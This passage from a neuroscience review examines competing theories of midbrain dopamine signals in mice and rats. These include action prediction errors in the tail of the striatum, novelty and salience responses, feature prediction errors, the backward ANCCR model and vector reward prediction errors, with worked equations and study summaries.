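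Stimulating the ventral striatum at the central port had no significant effect. In a separate free-choice test the pattern reversed, and ventral stimulation attracted mice to a port while tail stimulation did not. Ventral stimulation at the side ports during the sound task also did not bias choices. This complicates the reward interpretation, because an artificial reward signal arguably should have biased them.

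Natural variation in the tail response was consistent with this. After a larger response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice on the next trial, though this finding comes from only four mice. They also tended to follow a more similar path.

Lesions show that the region matters for learning the task. Mice with tail neurons destroyed before training learned more slowly than controls and had lower peak performance (11 lesioned mice, 10 controls). Destroying only the dopamine supply had a similar effect (9 lesioned mice, 5 controls). These mice moved between the ports as quickly as controls, so slow movement does not explain their poorer learning. The experimenters knew which mice had lesions, which is a weakness, though a computer scored the choices.

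A drug that blocks a receptor needed for strengthening connections also impaired learning when the team infused it into the tail during training. It had no effect on mice that already knew the task. Silencing the tail did impair those expert mice, so the tail seems both to help with learning and to store what was learned.

### A learner that cannot learn alone

A learner that only repeats its past actions will also repeat those that earn no reward. Greenstreet and colleagues built a model with two sets of connections from the sounds to the actions. The reward prediction error trains one set and a critic, and the action prediction error trains the other set. On each trial, the model adds the two outputs and some random noise, then takes the action with the highest total.

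With only the value-free set, the model stayed at chance because its first choices were random and it learned to repeat them. With only the reward-trained set, it learned the task. With both, it learned faster than with the reward-trained set alone, but this advantage appeared only after a while. Early learning depends entirely on reward. Once reward has made the mouse choose the correct turn more often than the wrong one, repeating past choices also favours the correct turn.

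The mice followed roughly this course. Silencing either type of output neuron in the tail barely changed choices early in training. The effects became consistent once the mice were right more than 65% of the time, which is about the level at which mice with lesions began to fall behind.

The model needed an extra assumption to explain why expert mice depend on the tail. If both sets of connections kept what they had learned, the reward-trained set could do the task alone. The researchers therefore let its connections weaken once reward was no longer surprising, and the value-free set then took over. They took this decay from earlier work on the striatum and did not measure it in their mice.

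The value-free learner has its own error signal and influences action, but it has no reward or goal of its own. In this model, the brain has two teaching signals and two controllers but only one reward, which determines which habits form. Finding dopamine neurons that do not respond to reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence for a second goal.

Habits of this kind can persist long after reinforcement stops. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the matching region in monkeys, where associations lasted more than 100 days without it. Their simulation of the dopamine signal suggests one cause. Dopamine in the tail never dipped when a mouse moved, so they removed negative errors from the simulation. In the worked example, the prediction for turning right would then stay at 0.5 instead of falling. Without negative errors, a learner can build a new habit beside an old one but has no direct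 way to erase the old one. The threat signal in the same region does not dip either, so it has the same limitation.

### Threat and action in the same place

Greenstreet and colleagues found no evidence that dopamine in the tail was unpleasant. Their mice did not avoid a place where light triggered dopamine release in the tail, even at a higher power than was needed to bias their choices. This result agrees with that of Zafiri and colleagues, whose stimulation did not create fear, but not with the results of the choice task of Menegas and colleagues. However, when Greenstreet and colleagues showed the same mice dark spots that expanded rapidly overhead, as an approaching predator would, they saw threat responses in the same region.

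The threat signal and the action error cannot be reduced to each other. If the threat signal were an action error, it would occur when a mouse suddenly bolts, because the mouse did not predict that action, and it should fade as bolting becomes routine. This would explain why responses to a moving threat decline over sessions, but not why the response moved from the shock to the warning tone in fear training. An action error has no term for the next prediction, so it can shrink but cannot move to an earlier event. A danger signal also cannot explain the responses in the sound task, which followed the angle of ordinary turns when nothing was dangerous.

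If both signals are real, different cells may carry them. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that Vglut2 neurons carry the threat error and Anxa1 neurons carry the action error, but their dopamine sensor could not tell these cells apart.

The Vglut2 half of this proposal is more convincing. Vglut2 axons are densest in the posterior striatum and respond more to an air puff than to water. They do respond to water, which the tail of the striatum supposedly does not, but they may be responding to the click of the valve that delivered the water in the experiments of Azcorra and colleagues. Greenstreet and colleagues moved their valves outside the box because earlier work had suggested that tail neurons respond to such clicks. A response to the click would also explain why the Vglut2 response did not grow with the size of the drop.

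Anxa1 axons would be an odd source for a signal in the tail, because Azcorra and colleagues found them tightly confined to the dorsolateral striatum and some small patches. Their treadmill also let mice run forwards but not turn, so their data don't show how any of the three types responds to a turn. Recording the Vglut2 and Anxa1 axons separately in the tail during the sound task would test the proposal directly.

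Greenstreet and colleagues go further and suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may be an action prediction error. Some evidence supports this. The movement signals that da Silva and colleagues recorded in the substantia nigra weakened as mice practised pressing a lever. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, studied mice behaving freely without a task, and Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the data as showing that dopamine depends on how predictable each action was from the one before. The Anxa1 signal is less clearly an action prediction error, because it rose with the size of an acceleration and Azcorra and colleagues did not test whether it fell with repetition.

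### When another part of the brain chose the action

Before the mouse experiments, *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) gave a different reason for dopamine to follow action. The basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, help select movements, but the motor cortex and the cerebellum also drive them. In the standard actor-critic model, the actor learns from the consequences of its own choices. If the cerebellum drives a movement that the basal ganglia would not have selected, the basal ganglia still receive an error for it, and the usual learning rule can go wrong.

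Their solution gives each action its own value. The best value belongs to the action that the basal ganglia would normally choose, and the value falls off with the square of the distance from it:

value of action = value of state − k × (action taken − usual action)²

Here k is a positive constant. The prediction error for an action then works out as

error = reward prediction error + k × (action taken − usual action)²

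Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar call the added term action surprise. Suppose a state has a value of 0.5, k is 1, and another brain region makes the arm push 0.4 units harder than usual. The learner expects a push this unusual to earn only 0.5 − 0.4² = 0.34. If a reward of 0.5 arrives and the episode ends, the ordinary reward prediction error is zero, but the new error is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16. Because the harder push did better than expected, the new error moves the usual action towards it.

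Simulations tested this rule on moving to a target in a square and reaching with a two-jointed arm, while a second controller took over some or all of the actions. The learner with action surprise did better than learners with reward error alone. It could learn even when the other controller chose every action, which learners without the added term could not do. The simulations used small networks on simple tasks, so they show that the rule can work but not that brains use it.

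The theory predicts that movement-related dopamine fades with practice, as observed. It also explains why these signals are stronger in the dorsal striatum, the presumed actor, than in the ventral striatum, the presumed critic. A stronger surprise signal in the actor trains it to imitate what the rest of the brain is doing, so the basal ganglia take over a skill sooner.

The tail of the striatum fits the theory less well. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar allow separate neurons to carry reward error and action surprise, but both groups must release dopamine in the same area. The tail seems to lack the reward error signal. That leaves only action surprise, which supports learning by imitation, much like the value-free learner. The dorsolateral striatum may fit the full rule better.

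### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question whether even the reward-related signal in the ventral striatum is an error signal. In their account, dopamine sets only how much the learner changes, and some other signal supplies the direction. In the standard account, dopamine supplies both.

Coddington and colleagues trained nine thirsty mice that had never done any task before. A tone sounded for half a second, and a second later sweetened water arrived whatever the mouse did. The mice still learned to collect the water sooner, partly by licking in preparation and partly by reacting faster when it arrived. They modelled this as policy learning, in which the learner adjusts its behaviour directly without first learning to predict reward. The error in their model is the difference between how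 long the mouse took to reach the water and how long it expected to take. A dopamine-like signal, the sum of one part for starting an action and another for sensing the reward, then scales how much the model learns from that trial.

The model reproduced the dopamine activity that the researchers recorded throughout training. When they changed it so that the dopamine-like signal carried the error instead, it ended up collecting water significantly more slowly. In the mice, the size of the early dopamine response to reward was related to the behaviour the animal learned hundreds of trials later, but not to how strongly the tone came to evoke a value-like response. The researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons at levels matched to natural activity, and report several effects that their model predicts but value learning does not.

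The two accounts are hard to separate by recording because the size of a learning update is the learning rate multiplied by the error, and signals that follow either one will often rise at the same moments. Mah, Golden and Constantinople, in *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, separated them by using the fact that animals learn faster when conditions keep changing. In their rats, dopamine followed the reward prediction error and not the learning rate. This is direct evidence against the rate account, at least for rats already trained on a task. Coddington and colleagues studied mice in their first few hundred trials, when there is little to predict and the mice still have to learn almost all of the behaviour. Dopamine could play a different role at that stage.

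## Dopamine signals for novelty, salience and neutral events

A tone that neither brings a reward nor leads the animal to expect one should produce no reward prediction error, but dopamine neurons often respond to such tones. Researchers have attributed these responses to novelty, salience and errors in predicting neutral events. These explanations are easy to confuse because a loud tone that the animal has never heard fits all three.

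Novelty depends on an animal's history with an event, so it fades as the event repeats. Salience is how strongly an event demands attention. Much of it comes from the event's physical strength, so a loud bang is still salient the hundredth time. An error in predicting a neutral event depends on what came just before. Suppose a doorbell always rings before a dog barks, and one day the dog barks without the bell. The bark is familiar and no louder than usual, but a listener who has learned the pattern makes a prediction error because no bell came first. An experimenter can separate these three explanations by repeating an event, changing its strength or changing what comes before it.

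### Novelty

Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (*Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, 2017) recorded from dopamine axons in mice learning what various cues predicted. In the tail of the striatum, new cues produced a strong response straight away, which then shrank by an amount that depended on what the cue turned out to predict. In the ventral striatum, new cues produced no response until the mice had experienced them with a reward. The tail axons also responded to rewarding, unpleasant and neutral events, whereas the ventral axons responded only to reward and cues that predicted it. The first response in the tail fits the idea that mice treat an unfamiliar object as a threat until they learn otherwise.

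Dopamine in the ventral striatum sometimes responds to novelty too, so novelty and reward signals are not cleanly split between the tail and the ventral striatum. Kutlu, Zachry and Melugin (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, played bursts of white noise at 85 decibels to five mice, six or seven times a session for two sessions, with no consequence. Dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, its inner part, rose at the first burst. The rise shrank within the first session and again from the first session to the second. These results may differ from those of the 2017 study because 85 decibels is loud, or because the two groups recorded from different parts of the ventral striatum.

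The response also seems to affect later learning. Animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met many times without consequence, an effect called latent inhibition. The standard learning rule does not produce this effect. A tone that leads to nothing keeps a value of 0, the same as a tone the animal has never heard, so a shock should make both frightening equally fast. Kutlu and colleagues presented one cue to mice 132 times over four sessions, then followed both this cue and a new one with foot shocks. The mice froze more to the new cue by the end of the first shock session, but the difference had gone by the end of the second, so familiarity had slowed learning without preventing it.

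During the first session of shocks, dopamine rose above its resting level for the new cue but not for the familiar one, though the difference between the two peaks was not statistically significant with five mice. When the shocks came in a different chamber from the earlier presentations, the slower learning and weaker dopamine response to the familiar cue both disappeared. The best evidence came from using light to raise or lower dopamine during the harmless presentations, which changed how readily the mice later learned about the cue.

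Novelty can also change responses to familiar events. In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) trained mice to expect a shock after a tone, then sometimes switched on an unexpected light with the tone. Five of the ten mice froze less when the light came on, and in those five it increased the dopamine response. It had no significant effect in the other five. In another test, a sudden light or tone during a long run of shocks made the next shock release more dopamine, provided the mouse had visibly noticed it.

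The researchers also left out the shock on one trial in five. Dopamine rose at about the time the shock was due, then stayed higher than it did after a real shock. The researchers treat the missing shock as a form of novelty, but it is also better than expected, so an ordinary reward prediction error would be positive then too. The response to the light is clearer evidence of a novelty signal, though it comes from very small groups.

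### Salience

Both Kutlu experiments came from Erin Calipari's laboratory at Vanderbilt University. The Transmitter reports that the group has found that dopamine release rises for unpleasant events such as foot shocks as well as for pleasant ones, as a salience signal would. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, had argued instead that punishment and salience excite dopamine neurons only slightly in properly controlled experiments.

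The answer may depend on where the dopamine ends up. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, measured dopamine in four places at once in seven thirsty mice. Two were in the striatum (the dorsal striatum and the lateral nucleus accumbens) and two outside it (the basolateral amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex). The mice learned that a tone announced a drop of water. The experimenters then sometimes gave water without the tone, left out the water, or delivered a puff of air, either alone or in place of the promised water. They fitted the responses in each region with a weighted sum:

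dopamine response = a × sensory strength + b × reward prediction error

The weight on sensory strength, a, did not differ significantly between the four regions. The weight on reward prediction error, b, was larger in the striatum than in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. When the water failed to arrive, dopamine fell in the striatum and rose in the other two regions. The air puff raised dopamine in all four, although it should have produced a negative reward prediction error. Dopamine levels in the two striatal regions rose and fell together from trial to trial, even before anything had happened, as did levels in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. The experimenters found no such link between the striatal regions and the other two, which is hard to reconcile with a single signal broadcast to the whole forebrain.

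This analysis is weakest on sensory strength, because Bouchard and colleagues assumed without measuring that an air puff is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water. The air puff also had the most negative prediction error, so sensory strength and prediction error were correlated (−0.62) and hard to separate. When they set the prediction error for air puffs to zero, the correlation weakened to −0.30 and the differences between regions stayed much the same. They also tested water alone, varying the amount from 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine rose with the size of the drop in every region, but less consistently in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex.

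The response to sensory strength came about 50 milliseconds before the response to reward prediction error. This fits an older proposal that dopamine neurons respond first to the occurrence of an event and then, once the brain has identified it, to its value. If so, some of the apparent salience neurons could be ordinary reward neurons with a large early response. However, the dopamine sensor's signal takes more than half a second to fade, so the sensor is poorly suited to measuring a gap of 50 milliseconds.

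### When the flavour changes

Novelty and sensory strength do not easily explain why dopamine neurons respond to a familiar reward of the wrong flavour. In 2017, researchers at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) either changed the number of drops a rat expected or changed only their flavour, keeping the value the same. Dopamine neurons that fired for extra drops also fired when only the flavour changed. NIDA's *Hot off the press* (2018) described errors about value as a special case of a more general error signal. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, found both kinds of response again in the rat VTA. They report that the flavour response depends in different ways on the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, two regions that store the details of rewarding events.

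Rats need this dopamine to learn from the change. Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning*, used light to suppress brief dopamine signals, and the rats failed to learn from a change in flavour that left value the same. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the reward before the cue. Animals trained in this order learn that the cue means the reward is over for now, but they also link the cue to that particular reward. Silencing the VTA dopamine neurons at the switch from reward to cue abolished both kinds of learning.

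### Learning when nothing is at stake

All these experiments used food or drink, so the ordinary reward error could still explain their results if the rewards differed in value in some hidden way. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, avoided this problem with sensory preconditioning. Rats were first presented with four neutral cues in pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D, without food. Next, B led to a food pellet and D to nothing. Finally, the rats were presented with A and C again. Neither cue had ever been paired with food, but control rats checked the food port more during A than during C. They must have learned that A led to B before this was useful, and later combined it with learning that B led to food.

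The main dopamine result comes from the first phase, when all four cues initially triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of 14 rats. These responses shrank over 12 trials, as expected if they reflected novelty. But the responses to B and D, each predicted by a preceding cue, shrank faster and further than the responses to A and C. The dorsomedial striatum showed the same pattern more weakly. When B was later paired with food, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

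Two more groups of rats served as controls for novelty. Partway through a session, the researchers reversed the pairs for five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. No cue was new, but the responses to B and D returned on the next trial, while those to A and C shrank slightly. For six other rats, the researchers swapped the partners, so that A led to D and C led to B. Every cue was familiar and in its usual position, but the responses to B and D rose again. This rise came late, one to three seconds after the cue began, perhaps because the rat needed time to recognise that the cue was the wrong one.

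The swap is the more important control for the question of a single reward. Some theorists treat novelty as a small extra reward that shrinks with repetition. An ordinary reward prediction error would then produce much of what Costa and colleagues saw. A would come to predict B's novelty bonus, so the response to B would shrink faster, and reversing the order would restore it. Costa and colleagues object that the responses to A and C should have grown if the cues themselves had value, but this argument works only against a bonus that does not fade. A novelty bonus has much more trouble explaining the swap, because B and D were equally familiar and should have carried equal bonuses. Still, the result comes from only six rats and depends on a time window that the researchers chose to suit the late response.

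The results of the final phase were less clear. A and C released similar amounts of dopamine in control rats, even though the rats behaved differently towards them. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) had found in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* that dopamine neurons respond to the inferred value of a cue that has never come with reward. When Costa and colleagues switched off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in eight rats, the response to A in the accumbens fell and the rats no longer preferred A to C. So the response to A seems to depend partly on inference, although the comparison in control rats didn't show this. Recordings alone can't show that dopamine builds the link between neutral cues, but Costa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a similar task in which dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for this learning.

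### Predicting features as well as reward

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, had already proposed a theory that covers errors of this kind. Their learner predicts features of the world, such as a sound or a taste. For each feature, it learns how much of that feature to expect from now on, with later occurrences counting for less. Every feature has its own error:

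feature error = feature now + γ × next prediction − present prediction

This is the temporal-difference error with a feature in place of the reward, where a feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Computer scientists call the full set of predictions the successor representation, because it describes each state by what tends to follow it. To find the value of a state, the learner multiplies each prediction by the reward that the feature brings and adds up the results:

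value = sum over features of (prediction × reward from that feature)

Suppose chocolate and vanilla are two features, and each gives a rat a reward of 1. The rat has learned to expect chocolate in its present state, so its predictions are 1 for chocolate and 0 for vanilla, and the state's value is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Vanilla arrives instead, and the trial ends. The chocolate error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the vanilla error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Multiplying each error by its feature's reward and adding the results gives the ordinary reward prediction error, which is 0, so a learner that used only this error would learn nothing. A learner that uses the separate feature errors, with a learning rate of 0.2, changes its predictions to 0.8 for chocolate and 0.2 for vanilla, and the value is still 1.

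Now suppose that the rat eats chocolate somewhere else and becomes ill, so the reward for chocolate falls to 0. The value of the state drops to 0.2 at once, before the rat has been back there. A learner that had stored only the value would still have it at 1, and would have to return and get less reward than it predicted before correcting it. The errors in this theory form a vector, but they are errors in predicting what will happen, and none of them belongs to a separate goal. The animal's wants affect only the reward from each feature, and the learner adds those rewards into one number.

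The older findings still fit this theory, because reward can be one of the features, and its error is then the ordinary reward prediction error. The theory must also account for neurons firing more when the flavour changes, since the errors of −1 for the missing flavour and 1 for the new one would cancel. Gardner and colleagues count negative errors at a quarter of their size, because dopamine neurons can raise their firing much further than they can lower it. The sum is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which would appear as a burst. They added up the errors for all features because nobody knew which neurons handled which feature. There is some evidence from rats that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons identifies the event the animal mispredicted.

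The theory has more trouble explaining what happens when the food makes rats ill after sensory preconditioning. The rats then respond less to a cue that was linked only to another cue. The model predicts no change, because that cue never came to predict food itself. Gardner and colleagues can account for the result by assuming that rats mentally replay the cues between sessions. If so, the illness should have less effect when the test follows soon afterwards, because there is little time for replay.

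Novelty is also hard to explain as a feature error. White noise played at random moments is almost as unpredictable the sixth time as the first, so its feature error should hardly shrink, but in the 2022 experiment by Kutlu and colleagues the dopamine response shrank within a single session. Costa and colleagues suggest that novelty, salience and both kinds of prediction error could all be errors about different things over different timescales. That may be right, but the idea is so broad that it is hard to test. Vijay Namboodiri raises a similar worry in The Transmitter about the reward theory, which he thinks could fit any data if modellers can choose the inputs freely.

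### Learning backwards from the reward

Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a replacement for reward prediction error as the explanation of dopamine release in the main reward pathway. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, start from the observation that an animal can wait until something important happens and then search its memory for what came before, instead of predicting what will follow every cue. Their model, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), compares how often a cue came before a reward with how often it would do so by chance. If a light came before nine rewards in ten, but before only one in ten moments picked at random, the difference is 0.8 and the light is probably a cause. ANCCR then uses Bayes' rule to turn this backward association into a forward prediction. In this model, dopamine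 signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause, and a cue itself becomes important once the animal has learned that it causes reward.

The two theories agree on most of the classic experiments. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed 11 tests on which they differ, and measured dopamine in the accumbens core of mice. They report that the results favoured their model in all 11. Five of the tests show the range:

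| What changed | Reward prediction error | Backward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice receive sugar water at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| The gap since the last drop is longer than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from cue to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds for good | Response to cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
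| Sugar stops following the cue | Response to cue disappears as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted it |
| A second cue comes before the first cue's sugar has arrived | Dip | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |

The first test is the most striking, because a reward prediction error can't be larger than the error for a completely unexpected reward. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which counts against the objection that they had to discover that sugar water was good.

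In other tests, the prediction depends on the version of the temporal-difference model. If the learner discounts later reward only slightly, delaying the sugar from three to nine seconds barely lowers the cue's value. Joe Paton, who directs the neuroscience programme at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had repeated the tests and could explain most of the data with reward prediction errors, though it had not yet published this work. He thinks Jeong and colleagues may have ruled out one version of the model but not the whole class. Namboodiri accepts this, but objects that no single version accounts for all the results and that animals presumably don't switch algorithms between experiments. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024) argues that a suitably generalised prediction error can explain responses to sensory features and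 movement, though some other findings still seem not to fit.

Qian and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish between the theories. After an animal learns that a cue brings reward, adding extra rewards without the cue weakens its response to the cue. Both theories can explain this. In the backward model, the response weakens because a smaller share of the rewards now follows the cue. If 100 rewards follow the cue and the experimenter adds 100 more, the share falls from 100% to 50%, whether or not a different cue announces the extra rewards. In a forward model, unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the original cue adds less, whereas the model attributes announced rewards to the second cue. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the original association more than announced ones, as the forward model predicts.

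*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes their conclusion. Animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as similar, so that announced rewards help maintain a general link between cues and reward, which protects the original cue. This could rescue the backward model, but it assumes that the animals in Qian's task generalised between the cues, which someone would have to show.

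The backward model has also gained some support since then. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Total training time stayed the same even when the number of rewards varied 20-fold. The same relationship held for cues that predict shocks. It follows from a learner that updates its memory at each reward and applies Bayes' rule. A temporal-difference learner can match it if its learning rate grows with the time between rewards, but that dependence has to be added as an extra assumption.

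Sensory preconditioning is harder for the backward model to explain. Sugar is important to a mouse from birth, and a cue for sugar becomes important through learning. But in the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the response to B depended on whether A had come first even before either cue had been paired with reward. The backward model would have to assume that a neutral cue is important enough for the rat to look for its cause.

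## Many different error signals from a single reward

Some dopamine neurons respond to scenery on one side of a corridor, or to how fast the animal is running. Two theories derive widely varied responses from a single scalar reward, so such neurons need not serve any other goal. In the first, each neuron computes a share of the reward prediction error from a few features of the situation. In the second, each neuron computes a complete error, but some neurons learn more from good surprises and others from bad ones, so they come to predict different amounts of reward. Both theories mainly concern the VTA and don't address the threat and action signals in the tail of the striatum.

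### Dopamine neurons in a virtual maze

In many recordings of single dopamine neurons, the animals do little besides wait and lick. For *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (2019), Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues gave 20 mice a harder task. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor on a screen around it while white towers appeared briefly to its left and right. At the end, it had to turn towards the side where more towers had appeared. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong turn led to a tone and a three-second wait. The mice chose correctly on about 78% of trials.

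The researchers implanted a thin lens above the VTA and used it to record calcium signals from 10 to 30 individual dopamine neurons at a time. They recorded 303 neurons in total, 292 in the VTA and 11 in the substantia nigra. They then fitted each neuron's activity with a statistical model based on what the mouse was seeing and doing. To measure how much one variable mattered, they removed it from the model and checked how much worse the fit became.

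| Period | Variable | Neurons affected | Average share of the explained activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Speed, acceleration and viewing angle | 45% | 32% |
| Running | Whether the previous trial had paid | 31% | 18% |
| Running | Position in the corridor | 30% | 22% |
| Running | Towers | 25% | 15% |
| Running | Whether the coming choice would be correct | 23% | 14% |
| Outcome | Reward | 77% | 75% |

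While the mouse ran, the neurons differed in which variable they followed and in how they responded to it. Most of the neurons that followed position became more active towards the end of the corridor, but some became less active. Many tower neurons preferred towers on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. At the outcome, most of this variety disappeared, and most neurons were more active when the mouse received water than when it did not. A clustering algorithm found five groups of neurons, each of which responded mainly to one variable during the run, and neurons from all five groups responded to reward. Neurons in the same group tended to lie near one another.

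Nathaniel Daw, who worked on the data, told The Transmitter that he had expected the classic model to explain them easily. It could not, because a single error broadcast to all the neurons should not rise in one and fall in another as the mouse passes the same spot.

The neurons did share a good deal of their activity, though. The behavioural variables explained only about 26% of the variation in a neuron's activity, but this rose to about 51% when Engelhard and colleagues added the activity of the other neurons in view. They suggest that electrical connections between neighbouring neurons or shared inputs could cause this common fluctuation.

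### Dividing one error among features

These neurons could still all serve one reward if each had a narrow view of the situation. Lee, Engelhard and colleagues, in *A vector reward prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, started from the way many programs estimate value in complicated tasks. The program describes the present state by a list of features, which are numbers that might stand for the position in the corridor or the count of towers on the left. It multiplies each feature by a weight, which it has learned from how that feature goes with later reward, and adds up the results:

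value = sum over features of (weight × feature)

In the textbook picture, all these products flow into one total, and every dopamine neuron receives the error computed from that total. But the connections that run from the cortex through the striatum to the dopamine neurons stay partly sorted, so a dopamine neuron might receive only some of the products. In the simplest version there are N features and one dopamine neuron for each. The neuron for feature i then computes

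error_i = reward ÷ N + w_i × (γ × next feature_i − present feature_i)

where w_i is the feature's weight and γ the discount factor. Every neuron gets the same share of the reward. The N errors add up to the ordinary reward prediction error, because the shares of reward make up the whole reward and the weighted features make up the next value and the present value.

Suppose there are two features, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2, and no discounting (γ = 1). The negative weight means that the second feature usually goes with less reward. The mouse takes a step and gets no reward, and the features go from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9. The value rises from 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.02 to 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.06, so the ordinary error is 0.08. The first neuron's error is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the second's is −0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.08. Although both features rose by 0.4, the first neuron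 fires more and the second fires less. Their errors sum to 0.08, the same as the ordinary error.

The mouse now receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so both next features are 0. The first neuron's error is 0.5 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.26, and the second's is 0.5 − 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.68. They sum to 0.94, which is the reward of 1 minus the value of 0.06. Both neurons now fire more. The maze recordings follow the same pattern. During the run there is no reward, so each neuron's response depends only on its own feature. At the end, each response also includes a share of the reward.

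Each dopamine axon branches over a large patch of striatum, so Lee and colleagues assume that the separate errors mix there and that every connection learns from their sum. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.94 × 0.6 to about 0.46, and the second by 0.1 × 0.94 × 0.9 to about −0.12. The value of the last state rises from 0.06 to 0.17. A learner with one broadcast error would make the same changes.

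The division changes what an electrode should pick up. Suppose both features stand at 1 just before the reward, and their weights have settled at 0.2 and 0.8. The value is 1, so the animal fully expects the reward of 1 and the total error is 0. But the first neuron's error is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the second's is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. A single neuron can therefore keep responding to a reward that the animal has learned to expect. A method that pools the light from many axons would add the two errors together and record the total of 0 that the classic theory predicts. This may be one reason why pooled recordings fit that theory better than single cells do.

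### An artificial agent in the same maze

To use the equation, the modeller needs a list of features, and nobody knows which ones a mouse's brain uses. Lee and colleagues took theirs from an artificial neural network that they trained in a shortened version of the virtual maze. The network detected visual patterns in grey video frames and passed the result to 64 units with memory, so that it could keep track of the towers. A critic used the outputs of these units to estimate value, and an actor used them to choose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. After about 130,000 trials, the network chose correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers then stopped the training, treated each of the 64 units as a feature, and calculated one error for each feature.

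The error signals varied in much the same ways as the dopamine neurons. Some depended on the viewing angle, others ramped up or down with position, and others responded more to towers on one side. At the end of the corridor, nearly all were larger when there was a reward than when there wasn't. The researchers did not build this variety into the network, which they trained only to earn a single scalar reward.

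Some of the errors also reflected features unrelated to reward. The wallpaper of the virtual corridor repeats every 43 centimetres, and the same repetition appeared in the 64 errors. This prediction has not been tested in mice, because the mouse experiment did not include the required condition, a run without towers at a fixed viewing angle.

A neuron that responds to towers on the left might be a visual neuron, but if it carries a share of the reward prediction error, its response should also depend on whether the tower makes water more or less likely. When the left side is ahead by five towers to two, another tower on the left makes the correct answer clearer and water more likely. Lee and colleagues call this a confirmatory cue. A left tower is disconfirmatory when the left side is behind, because it makes the trial harder and water less likely. The network's tower-selective errors were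 larger, on average, for confirmatory cues. The researchers then went back to the mouse recordings and found the same difference, with much stronger responses to confirmatory towers.

A plain visual response would not produce this result, since the two kinds of tower look alike, but attention might. A mouse that already favours the left may watch the left wall more closely, and the comparison does not rule that out.

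A second comparison was between responses to reward after hard and easy trials. In a hard trial, the numbers of towers are nearly equal and the mouse has less reason to expect water, so a reward should produce a larger error. On average it did, both in the network and in the 303 neurons. But the size of the effect varied widely between neurons, and in some it was reversed. The model predicts this variation because each neuron receives an equal share of the reward but subtracts only its own part of the prediction.

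### How much the fit proves

Joshua Dudman, whose group favours the learning-rate account of dopamine, accepts that the model solves its task, but told The Transmitter that it fits the data only qualitatively. The comparison supports his criticism. The network moved at a constant speed and chose among three actions, while the mice ran freely on a ball. Its responses to towers also had a different time course from those of the mice, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the slow calcium signal. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the evidence is that the two populations vary in similar ways. Other networks trained on the same maze might well show similar variation.

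A deeper problem is that researchers can choose the features freely, and some list of features could reproduce almost any pattern of responses. *Memory-specific encoding activities of the ventral tegmental area dopamine and GABA neurons* describes VTA neurons that fired differently on left and right routes through a maze when the animal had to remember which way to go. The difference was much smaller when a cue guided the animal and it had no choice to make, although the maze and the rewards were the same. The paper argues that differences in expected reward cannot explain this. A feature-specific model could explain it by adding a feature for the remembered route, but only once the result was known. The theory is still testable because a response to any feature should also depend on what that feature implies about reward, as it did for the towers.

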